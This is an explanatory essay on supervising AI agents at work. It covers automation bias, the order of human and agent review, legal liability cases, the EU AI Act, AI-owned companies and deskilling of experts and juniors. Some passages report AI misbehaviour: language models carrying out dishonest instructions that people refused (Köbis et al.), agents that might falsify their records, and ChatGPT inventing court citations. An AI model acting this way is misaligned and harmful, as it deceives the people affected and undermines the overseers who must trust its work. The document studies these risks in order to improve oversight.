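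Bainbridge also saw a problem that more attention would not solve. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more information, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough for the task, it is unclear why the operator's judgment should override the computer's decision when they differ.

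Later experiments support the point about attention. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters résumés to assess, with AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the résumés less accurately than those with the worse AI. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It suggests that a company can improve its AI and get worse decisions, at least until the AI is so much better than the recruiters that their lack of effort does little harm.

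People checking AI output can also overrule it when it is right. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an experiment in which people judged whether claims were true, with and without AI predictions. Their preregistered plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants in the second round, each judging eight claims under each of several conditions. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, yet they still gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own knowledge.

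In an interview with the writer Peter Krass, Moehring said that people consistently fail to make the best use of AI predictions. One common mistake is to ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own. If both drew on the same newspaper article, the AI's agreement is not a second piece of evidence.

*An Economy of AI Agents* cites this experiment as showing that full delegation to AI beats combinations of people and AI. It does beat having people decide every case after seeing the AI's prediction, but Agarwal and colleagues found that it is better still to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest. An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the AI is confident about 600 of 1,000 claims and gets 95% of them right, but gets only 55% of the other 400 right. People who see its predictions get 85% of the first group right, because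 they sometimes overrule it, and 65% of the second. The AI alone gets 790 claims right and these people get 770, but giving the AI the first group and the people the second gets 830 right.

| Who decides | Confident cases right | Uncertain cases right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 570 | 220 | 790 |
| Person with AI advice decides everything | 510 | 260 | 770 |
| AI takes confident cases, person takes the rest | 570 | 260 | 830 |

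Full delegation beats joint work by 20 claims, and dividing the cases beats full delegation by 40. Agarwal and colleagues found that once a company divides the cases this way, showing people the AI's predictions adds almost nothing. The policy requires an AI that is confident only when it is likely to be right. The evidence for it also comes from single claims with known answers, while an agent that spends a day on a task may be sure of most steps and wrong about one.

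Showing people the AI's reasoning does not reliably enable them to check its work. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people checked facts with an AI that split each claim into steps and supplied documents for them. They scored 66% on average, while the AI alone scored 70%. They made an effort, since they worked on the intermediate steps and did not always follow the AI's advice. But 71% of them had little or no background in fact-checking, so a professional might well have beaten the AI.

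The review by Vaccaro and colleagues is the best guide to whether these experiments are typical. Across 1,955 results, people with generative AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. Only 171 results also measured the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Their earlier review, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, found much the same.

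An average over such different experiments is a poor guide to any one company, and most of the studies didn't measure what happens after months of working this way. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that adding a person to a capable AI makes its decisions more accurate. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for instance by taking different subtasks. Vaccaro and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, but it is consistent with the fact-checking result.

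### Letting people disagree first

People might review better if they made up their own minds before seeing the AI's answer. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tests a method in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In the paper's tests, this method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions.

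The hybrid saves human work because the machine makes one of the first two judgments on each case. Suppose that each person and the machine are right 80% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 cases, the first person and the machine agree on 680, and they are right on 640 of those. The second person decides the other 320 and gets 256 right, for a total of 896. A vote among three people, with the third voting only to break ties, would be just as accurate but would take 2,320 human decisions, compared with 1,320 for the hybrid.

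The weak point is the 40 cases where the person and the machine agree on the wrong answer, because nobody checks those again. If their mistakes overlap more, so that they are wrong together 120 times, the number of correct answers falls to 848, which is still better than one person alone. But a person who has worked beside the same agent for two years may have picked up its way of judging cases, and then her agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

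It also requires a person to judge every case from scratch, which companies with many agents want to avoid. Software developers are moving away from case-by-case review. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In an earlier study of the product, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company found that new users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

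This could mean that people grow careless with familiarity, or that they learn to watch for trouble instead of approving each step. The interruptions favor the second explanation, but they don't show how often people failed to interrupt when they should have.

### Who should decide last

When a person and an agent both review a decision, a company has to choose who goes last. The usual choice is the person. Zhong's rule, from *Optimal Integration*, gives the last word to whoever has the higher ratio c/n, where c is the chance of correcting a wrong decision and n is the chance of spoiling a right one.

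Suppose a decision-maker corrects a share c of the wrong decisions it receives and makes a share n of the right ones wrong. If a share x arrives wrong, the share that leaves wrong is x(1 − c) + (1 − x)n. x cancels out of the comparison between the two possible orders, so the decision-maker with the higher c/n should go second, however many errors there were at the start. The order matters because the second decision-maker can correct errors the first one adds, but its own errors reach the customer.

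| | Chance of correcting an error (c) | Chance of adding one (n) | c/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| Today's agent | 90% | 5% | 18 |
| Improved agent | 90% | 1% | 90 |

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 decisions are wrong. If today's agent checks them first and a person second, 43 are wrong at the end. In the opposite order, 55 are. The person should therefore go last, even though the agent is much better at finding errors. In that order, the agent cuts the errors from 200 to 60, and the person cuts them from 60 to 43. Zhong makes the general point that the last layer may not remove the most errors, and that its job is mainly to avoid adding new ones.

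With the improved agent, it is now better for the person to go first. This leaves 19 wrong decisions, compared with 31 if she goes last and 28 if the agent works without her. A final human check is therefore slightly worse than none, because she corrects 17 bad decisions but spoils about 19 good ones. In general, a final reviewer does harm when the share of wrong decisions among those reaching her falls below n/(c + n), which for this person is 3.2%. A reviewer who was useful last year can become harmful just because the agent improved.

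She will probably change, though. If Bainbridge and Dell'Acqua are right, people who rarely see errors correct a smaller share of them. If her c fell from 60% to 20%, her ratio would drop from 30 to 10, and even today's agent should go last. The company that, according to Huxiu, hoped to hire over 90% fewer reviewers expected each one to do twice the work, which seems likely to lower c as well.

*An Economy of AI Agents* asks how much efficiency a company would give up by insisting that a person make the final decision. With the improved agent above, the loss is 12 extra errors per 1,000 decisions. That may be acceptable in exchange for being able to stop the agent, but the company should know that it is making this trade. The rule also treats all errors as equal. A reviewer who adds 19 small mistakes but prevents one ruinous payment is worth having, and a company can account for this by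 weighting errors by their cost before calculating the ratios.

Zhong's rule applies when people agree on what the right decision is. Other tasks may call for a different order. *Beliefs in Decision-Making Cascades* (2018) models people who misjudge probabilities in predictable ways, and finds that an accurate AI can work well advising a person, while a noisier AI may be better used to make the decision after hearing the person's view. It quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's stronger view that people and machines work well together "provided the machine has the last word". When the task is to search for a good option, *When Should AI Follow?* (2025) notes that the usual arrangement, in which the machine searches widely and a person then chooses, has rarely been compared with the alternatives.

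### Measuring what gets through

Nobody has yet measured how many serious errors get past review as agents produce more, though this matters most for judging whether people can check agents' work. Revert rates, approval rates and reading hours are easier to collect, but any of them can look good while the number of missed errors rises.

A company with Anthropic's records could test whether people can check agents' work by randomly assigning finished pieces to different kinds of review. Some would go out after automatic tests alone, some after review by another agent, some after a person had read them, and some would reach a person only if the agent was uncertain or the stakes were high. Work that could do real damage would have to stay out of the first group. Experts would then redo a sample from each group without seeing the agent's answer or knowing how it had been reviewed. They would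 not share the agent's framing of the problem, so they could find errors that the first review missed.

This would take a lot of expert time. To tell an error rate of 1% from one of 0.5% with reasonable confidence, the experts would need to redo roughly 4,700 pieces of work in each group. At half an hour each, that is more than a year's work for one person per group. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* proves that safe automation needs some minimum amount of expert evaluation, whatever method a company uses, so better statistics can't reduce the work below that minimum. A company could start with the few kinds of work where errors are most common or most harmful.

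The experiment would also have to run longer than Anthropic's 90 days, because some contract errors and security flaws take years to appear. The company would need to repeat it as output grew. If output rose tenfold while the hours of human review and the total cost of the errors that got through did not rise, selective checking would be keeping up with output. If that cost rose faster than output, adding agents would be making the company's work less reliable, whatever its revert rate.

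## Who answers when an agent causes harm

Some errors will get past review however a company arranges it, and the people they hurt will want compensation. The law has long dealt with such claims when an employee made the mistake. Suppose a clerk at a building supplier carelessly tells a customer that a beam will carry a load it can't, and her ceiling comes down. She can sue the supplier under vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it trained and supervised them well. The supplier can then question, discipline or dismiss the clerk.

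Agency law can similarly bind a company to promises its employees make. If the clerk offers a discount he had no permission to give, the supplier may still have to honor it, because a customer can reasonably assume that someone behind the counter has authority to quote prices. Directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who made no good-faith effort to monitor serious risks. In 2019, the state's supreme court let such a suit go ahead against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no process for overseeing food safety.

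### Replacing the clerk with an agent

Suppose the supplier now uses an agent, which gives the same bad advice. Liability for the agent's promises is fairly clear, because courts generally treat a program as a tool of whoever uses it. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) cites a 1972 American ruling that held an insurer to a policy renewal its computer had issued. Directors also keep their duties when a firm uses agents. A board that lets agents run a dangerous process arguably needs better monitoring than before, but shareholders have to show bad faith, so even a poor monitoring system usually protects the directors.

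Vicarious liability is harder to apply because it passes an employee's wrong up to the employer, and software has no legal duties and so cannot commit a wrong. The customer may have to show that the supplier itself was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the agent, or that the agent was a defective product. Suppose the supplier tested the agent thoroughly, and it gives bad structural advice once in 100,000 conversations. A court might decide that the supplier had taken reasonable care. The customer would then get nothing for her ceiling, although she would have won if a well-trained clerk had carelessly given her the same advice.

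An agent can produce an explanation on request, but the explanation may not describe what led to its answer. Switching off an agent doesn't serve as a warning to others the way dismissing a clerk does. Correcting every copy at once is more useful, and the supplier can do this if it can work out what went wrong.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It suggested that he could apply for the lower fare after traveling, but employees later told him that the airline did not allow this (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, 2024).

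Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

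The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because a small claims decision does not bind other courts. Sookman thinks a company could defend itself by explaining how it trained and tested its system, but the airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. He also mentions a report that the chatbot did not use AI at all. The tribunal therefore did not have to decide how much testing is enough when an agent makes a promise that its careful owner did not foresee.

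### The supplier as the employer's agent

Moffatt had one obvious company to sue. Derek Mobley says that employers rejected him for more than 100 jobs he applied for through Workday's hiring software. He sued Workday, alleging that its screening discriminated by race, age and disability. The court found that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that an employer's agent can count as an employer under federal discrimination law.

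The "agent" here is Workday, a company that can defend itself in court and pay damages, not its software. In her 2024 ruling, Judge Rita Lin distinguished software that takes part in a decision from software that mechanically applies an employer's own criteria. If that distinction holds, a supplier's legal exposure will grow with how much authority its products actually have over decisions.

The court has not ruled on the merits. In May 2025 it provisionally let applicants bring an age discrimination claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January, as two federal appeals courts have held, that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from policies that merely have a worse effect on older people. In June 2026 the court granted part of a Workday motion to dismiss and denied the rest, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal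 Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (2026). On 10 November, Workday asked the judge to break up the group bringing the age claim and to refuse to certify wider classes that could include millions of applicants. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

In the filings that Bot Mutiny summarizes, Workday argues that it only sells software and did not reject anyone itself. It says each employer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features, and recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. In their declarations, applicants described the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not.

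That last argument is not very strong, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. A better test would compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants with and without the features. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data they obtained contains no ages.

An employer can therefore blame the software while the supplier blames the employer, and a rejected applicant may be unable to find out which is right. Hundreds of companies each hold part of the evidence, so the accountability boundary that Hydari and Muzaffar describe is hard to locate here. This is why the dispute over group claims matters. If proving what the software did takes $500,000 of expert work, hardly any applicant could pay for it alone, but 15,000 applicants could split the bill at about $33 each.

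According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims. Applicants would still have to show that discrimination occurred.

### What the EU requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act is meant to put a capable person in place before any harm occurs. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, including many that companies use to recruit or manage staff and to judge people's creditworthiness. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Developers must also supply it in a form that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias.

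The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organizations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them.

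Neither article specifies how many decisions one person may oversee or what share of errors she should catch. A company could give a supervisor fifty agents, a stop button and a training course on automation bias, and claim to comply. Knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, and she would still lack the time to read most of the work. A regulator could reply that a supervisor without enough time lacks the "necessary support" required by Article 26, and that requirement may prove to be the most useful part of the article. Six months of logs could also be too few for a slow-moving error, given that Robodebt's income averaging lasted about four years, though the act requires longer storage where a system's purpose calls for it.

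Many office agents fall outside these rules. An agent that writes code, checks invoices or refunds customers is usually not high-risk. An AI-first hiring rule does not count as a high-risk system either, because a manager applies it and no software assesses applicants.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says that rules for the uses listed in the act, such as recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. The EU delayed the rules partly because the standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management,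 and were still working on the rest.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the German credit agency SCHUFA could itself be making such decisions when it produced scores that lenders relied on heavily, even though the lenders formally decided. By that reasoning, a company might not escape the restriction just by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

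### Dishonesty without an order

Oversight rules mostly assume that the people in charge want their agents to behave. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested what people do when they gain from a machine's dishonesty, in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw the results of die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to report for them.

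| How the rolls were reported | Participants who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | About 95% |
| A machine followed the participant's explicit rules | About 75% |
| A machine learned from example reports the participant chose | Fewer than with explicit rules |
| A machine pursued a goal the participant set, between accuracy and profit | 12% to 16% |

Someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die shows a one, but someone who sets the goal to profit can leave the lie to the machine. The pattern held whether participants had to delegate or could choose to.

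Köbis and colleagues also had participants write instructions for language models and for other people, using the die-roll task and a tax-reporting task. Participants did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked people to. But the models carried out most of the fully dishonest instructions, while human agents refused most of them even though they would have earned more by complying. Warning the models reduced cheating, especially when the warning forbade the particular kind of cheating, but usually did not stop it completely.

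The sums were small, and newer models may refuse more often. The finding about goals depends less on the model, because it concerns what people ask for. It is also more troubling for companies, since managers normally give agents goals. A claims manager who wants a human handler to reject valid claims has to tell him to do it, and he can refuse or later repeat the order in court. If she tells an agent to cut payouts by 10%, she has given no unlawful order and no handler can testify. The insurer would still owe the money, but her intent would be harder to prove. The best evidence might be the agent's logs, if they show that she saw what it was doing and let it continue.

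### The moral crumple zone

That manager might escape blame, while someone with less power could get too much of it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people blame the nearest human operator when a system fails, even though the operator had limited control over it. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

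One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts blamed on the operators. When a light on their control panel went out, they thought a valve had closed. The light going out meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, which was stuck open.

A newer case is harder to classify because the worker who was charged had some control, but her employer had designed a job that people are known to do badly. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The software had failed to recognize her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking and cut the test crew from two people to one. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking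 at her phone and would probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. They also criticized Uber for doing too little about the complacency that comes from supervising automation.

Whether a sign-off role fits Elish's description depends on what the signer could have done. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers could have looked the cases up in minutes, so the blame matched their control. An audit partner who signs 200 opinions a year is far less likely to catch an error in any one of them, but she still bears some responsibility if she set that workload and shares the profits.

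The closest fit is an employee whose manager's quota gives her two minutes for each document, and who misses her target whenever she sends one back. Her name is on every approval, so the company can blame her when something goes wrong. This is a problem for the view that responsibility keeps people in their jobs, because a company could keep her mainly to have someone to blame.

### Making someone pay

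*An Economy of AI Agents* approaches the problem through identity. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE so that it could tax people, and companies today have to register before they can sue or be sued. AI agents have no equivalent. One remedy is to register every agent that makes contracts to an identified person or company who would be legally accountable for everything the agent does.

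This would go further than most existing law, which rarely holds people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent. Agency law also limits a principal's liability to acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority, and that limit is hard to determine when the only instruction is to make $1 million. With registration, a victim would at least know whom to sue, though the registered party might be unable to pay.

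Suppose a small firm has $200,000 in assets and runs an agent with a 2% chance each year of causing $2 million in damage. A safeguard costing $10,000 a year would halve that chance. It would prevent an expected $20,000 of harm a year, so it is worth its cost overall. But the firm can lose only its $200,000, so the safeguard would save the firm an expected $2,000 a year, and the firm is better off without it.

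Strict liability would make the firm pay however careful it had been. The customer with the fallen ceiling would no longer have to prove carelessness, but the firm would have no more money to pay her. Lawmakers could instead make the agent's supplier liable. A large supplier can pay and can fix every copy of the agent, but it may not know how each firm uses it.

The EU is moving partly in this direction with a 2024 directive that extends strict product liability to software, including AI, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can seek compensation for injury, property damage or loss of data, but not for purely financial losses, so someone whose insurer's AI agent wrongly refused a claim would usually need another route.

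Compulsory insurance deals with the shortage of money more directly. An insurer that could verify the safeguard could lower the premium by up to $20,000, which would give the firm a reason to buy the safeguard. However, agents share faults. If 1,000 such firms have the safeguard and each has a 1% annual chance of a $2 million claim, the insurer should expect about 10 claims a year. If the accidents are independent, it would face more than 20 claims in a year less than once every 500 years. But if all the firms use the same model and one fault affects them all, the insurer might see no claims for decades and then owe $2 billion in one year.

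The most radical proposal is to treat the agent as a legal person, like a corporation. It could sue and be sued in its own name, but *An Economy of AI Agents* points out that it would need assets a court could seize. In the example, an agent with $50,000 could pay only a fortieth of the damage. If nobody else were liable, the safeguard would reduce expected liability by $500, a twentieth of its cost. Companies could also shield themselves by giving their riskiest work to such agents, as some now do with subsidiaries. A law could require each agent to hold more assets or buy insurance, but those requirements would then be what protects the victim, and it is unclear what personhood would add.

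Registration with insurance looks more promising, because it leaves a person or company with something to lose. Registries could also keep records of agents' past behavior. *An Economy of AI Agents* asks whether an agent that once broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should be permanently blacklisted, and warns that agents might erase or falsify their records. An owner could also start a fresh copy under a new name, so the record would have to follow the owner and the underlying model as well.

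### Companies with no human members

An agent may be able to gain some of the powers of a legal person under existing law. The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that it could act through a limited liability company (LLC). A person sets up the company, writes an operating agreement that commits it to act on a program's decisions, and then withdraws. The company then has no members but can still own property and sign contracts.

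American states commonly dissolve an LLC that goes without members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern argued that under some statutes the operating agreement could override this rule. He later described a way around it in which a founder makes two LLCs members of each other and then leaves both. Each company's only member is then the other company, and no human owns either.

Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that this misreads the statutes, and that courts would be unlikely to let a founder create a new kind of legal person through a gap that no legislature intended. Other laws are also obstacles. British companies must have at least one human director, and Delaware requires the directors of its corporations to be human, though not the managers of its LLCs.

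In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki argued, by contrast, that Bayern's method would work and that criminals would find it especially attractive, because such a company has no body to imprison and could copy itself. He also doubted that governments would close the gap, since states and countries compete for company registrations, and one that required human members could lose business to others.

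Scherer's reading seems the safer guide to what a court would do if someone challenged such a company. But someone would first have to notice that the company has no people in it, and few people have a reason to look if it pays its bills and files its forms. Companies like this could make up the production web that worries Kulveit and colleagues, and if Bayern is right, current law would allow them. Bayern's argument also weakens the reassurance that all the profits from agents must eventually belong to a human.

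### What rulings and incident records could settle

The March 2027 hearing will be about whether applicants can sue Workday as groups. Only a later ruling can settle whether Workday acted as the employers' agent. If it did, suppliers whose agents make decisions should expect to share liability for those decisions. If Workday wins because recruiters made the decisions, employers will need records of what those recruiters looked at. Another useful case would involve a company that tested its agent carefully, disclosed the results and still harmed a customer. The court would then have to choose between compensating the customer and accepting that reasonable care was enough.

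Court cases are a poor guide to how often people take the blame for agents, since most disputes are settled or never reach a lawyer. Incident records could give a better picture if they included who approved the agent's work, how long that person had to review it, what information they could see, whether they could have stopped the agent, and what happened to them afterward. The United States has collected confidential reports of aviation mistakes and near misses since the 1970s, and it offers people who report them some protection from penalties to encourage reporting.

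Investigators could then give independent experts the same documents and time that the original reviewer had. If nine out of ten experts also missed the error, she had little chance of catching it, but if nine out of ten found it, holding her responsible would be fair. A company that disciplined its reviewers about equally often in both cases would be using them to absorb blame.

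## Whether human judgment survives when fewer juniors are hired

Investigators need other experts for comparison when they judge whether a reviewer could have caught an error. Companies also need experts to write tests, redo samples of agents' work and take over when an agent fails. They can run short of experts because experienced people get out of practice, juniors never learn the work, or people leave with knowledge that nobody wrote down. An expert who is out of practice may recover quickly, but training a new one takes years.

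### Experts who get out of practice

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centers that in late 2021 introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. The centers used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months after it arrived with those done in the three months before.

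Before the AI system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. Afterward, on days when the system was off, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the study is stronger evidence that detection fell than it is for the size of the fall. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

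On days when the system was on, the rate was 25.3%. The AI therefore seemed to help compared with the same doctors' unaided work that month, but not compared with how they had worked before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have overstated the benefits of AI for this reason. A company could make the same mistake by testing an agent against employees who already rely on it.

A serious weakness of the study is that the centers became much busier. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland suspended its screening program and they took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says that haste or tiredness could explain the lower rate. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill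 in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. Rates fell furthest at the two centers where they had been highest, perhaps partly because those centers had begun with an unusually good few months.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published letter about the study, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". If a tool reliably spots growths, a doctor may spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They think this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate checks of how well doctors do with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that proper trials should come next.

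A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
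|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after AI. But the trial could have missed a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors' rate after AI runs from about 23% to 31%.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the time of the final measurements, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish doctors' loss may therefore come from a habit that wears off. That would help hospitals that can turn the system off for a while, but most companies that adopt agents have no plan to stop using them. Their employees are more like the Polish doctors, who used the tool regularly and sometimes had to work without it.

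Even a steady detection rate could hide a problem. In a three-year Japanese study, doctors' unaided detection rate did not decline. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, points out that the doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. The letter suggests that the system may draw attention to small, harmless growths and away from dangerous ones.

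*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. One study is too little to conclude that experts generally lose their skills when they work with AI. But all of the doctors in that study were still doing the colonoscopies themselves, and people get much less practice when an agent does the whole task.

### Juniors who never learn

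The evidence is better that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place, because it comes from a randomized trial. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior software engineers two tasks that required a programming library none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant, and everyone took a quiz on the tasks afterward.

The engineers with AI scored 17% lower, which Anthropic equates to nearly two letter grades. They were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding errors, which are the skills someone needs to check an agent's work. They finished slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. The research took place at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and so had no commercial reason to want this result.

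Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. According to InfoQ (2026), those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. However, the engineers chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious to begin with. The Decoder reports that engineers without AI ran into more errors, which apparently helped them understand the library. If so, engineers miss some of that learning when an assistant prevents every error.

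A quiz taken minutes after one short task cannot show what happens over a six-year apprenticeship. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practice and compete, from 2018 to 2025 and looks for signs of AI use in how they practiced. Users with stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those who had made the rosters for major student contests that ban AI.

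One explanation is that students who expect to compete without AI are careful to learn from it. The paper favors the explanation that these contests select people who were already using AI to learn and reject those who used it to avoid learning. In either case, juniors who have learned the work and those who haven't might produce similar everyday output, but a company could tell them apart by testing them without AI.

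In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. In an office where an agent is always available and managers track how much people use it, asking is about as easy as it can be, so workers may find help harder to resist.

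### Fewer beginners

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month and found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most AI-exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other occupations.

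Employment of these young workers in exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and most of the young workers' gap comes from weaker hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues examine several explanations besides AI.

| Other explanation | Evidence for and against |
|---|---|
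| Higher interest rates | The gap remains after adjusting for them and kept widening long after they peaked |
| Remote work | The gap remains after adjusting for it, although economists at Stripe blame remote work for most of the fall in young graduates' employment |
| Education | The gap shrinks after adjusting for how much education occupations require |
| Earlier trends | Exposed occupations were already diverging around the pandemic, but had roughly returned to their earlier position by November 2022 |
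| An unusual sample | The gap is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys |

Education is the hardest factor to interpret because AI may be best at knowledge people learn from books, in which case adjusting for education would remove part of AI's own effect. The strongest evidence that AI plays a role is that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their work. Interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

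The cause of the decline in junior hiring matters less for the supply of future experts than for the debate about jobs. A 23-year-old whom no accounting firm hires does not become an experienced accountant, whether firms were worried about interest rates or had bought agents. The cause still affects the remedy, because lower interest rates could bring back jobs that disappeared when borrowing was expensive, but not jobs that agents now do.

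### A shortage that takes years to appear

Suppose a firm has 100 senior staff. Eight leave each year, and eight juniors who have finished six years of training replace them, so 48 juniors are in training at any time. The firm then adopts an AI-first hiring rule and hires only three juniors a year.

| End of year | Juniors in training | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 100 |
| 3 | 33 | 100 |
| 6 | 18 | 100 |
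| 7 | 18 | 95 |
| 9 | 18 | 85 |
| 12 | 18 | 70 |

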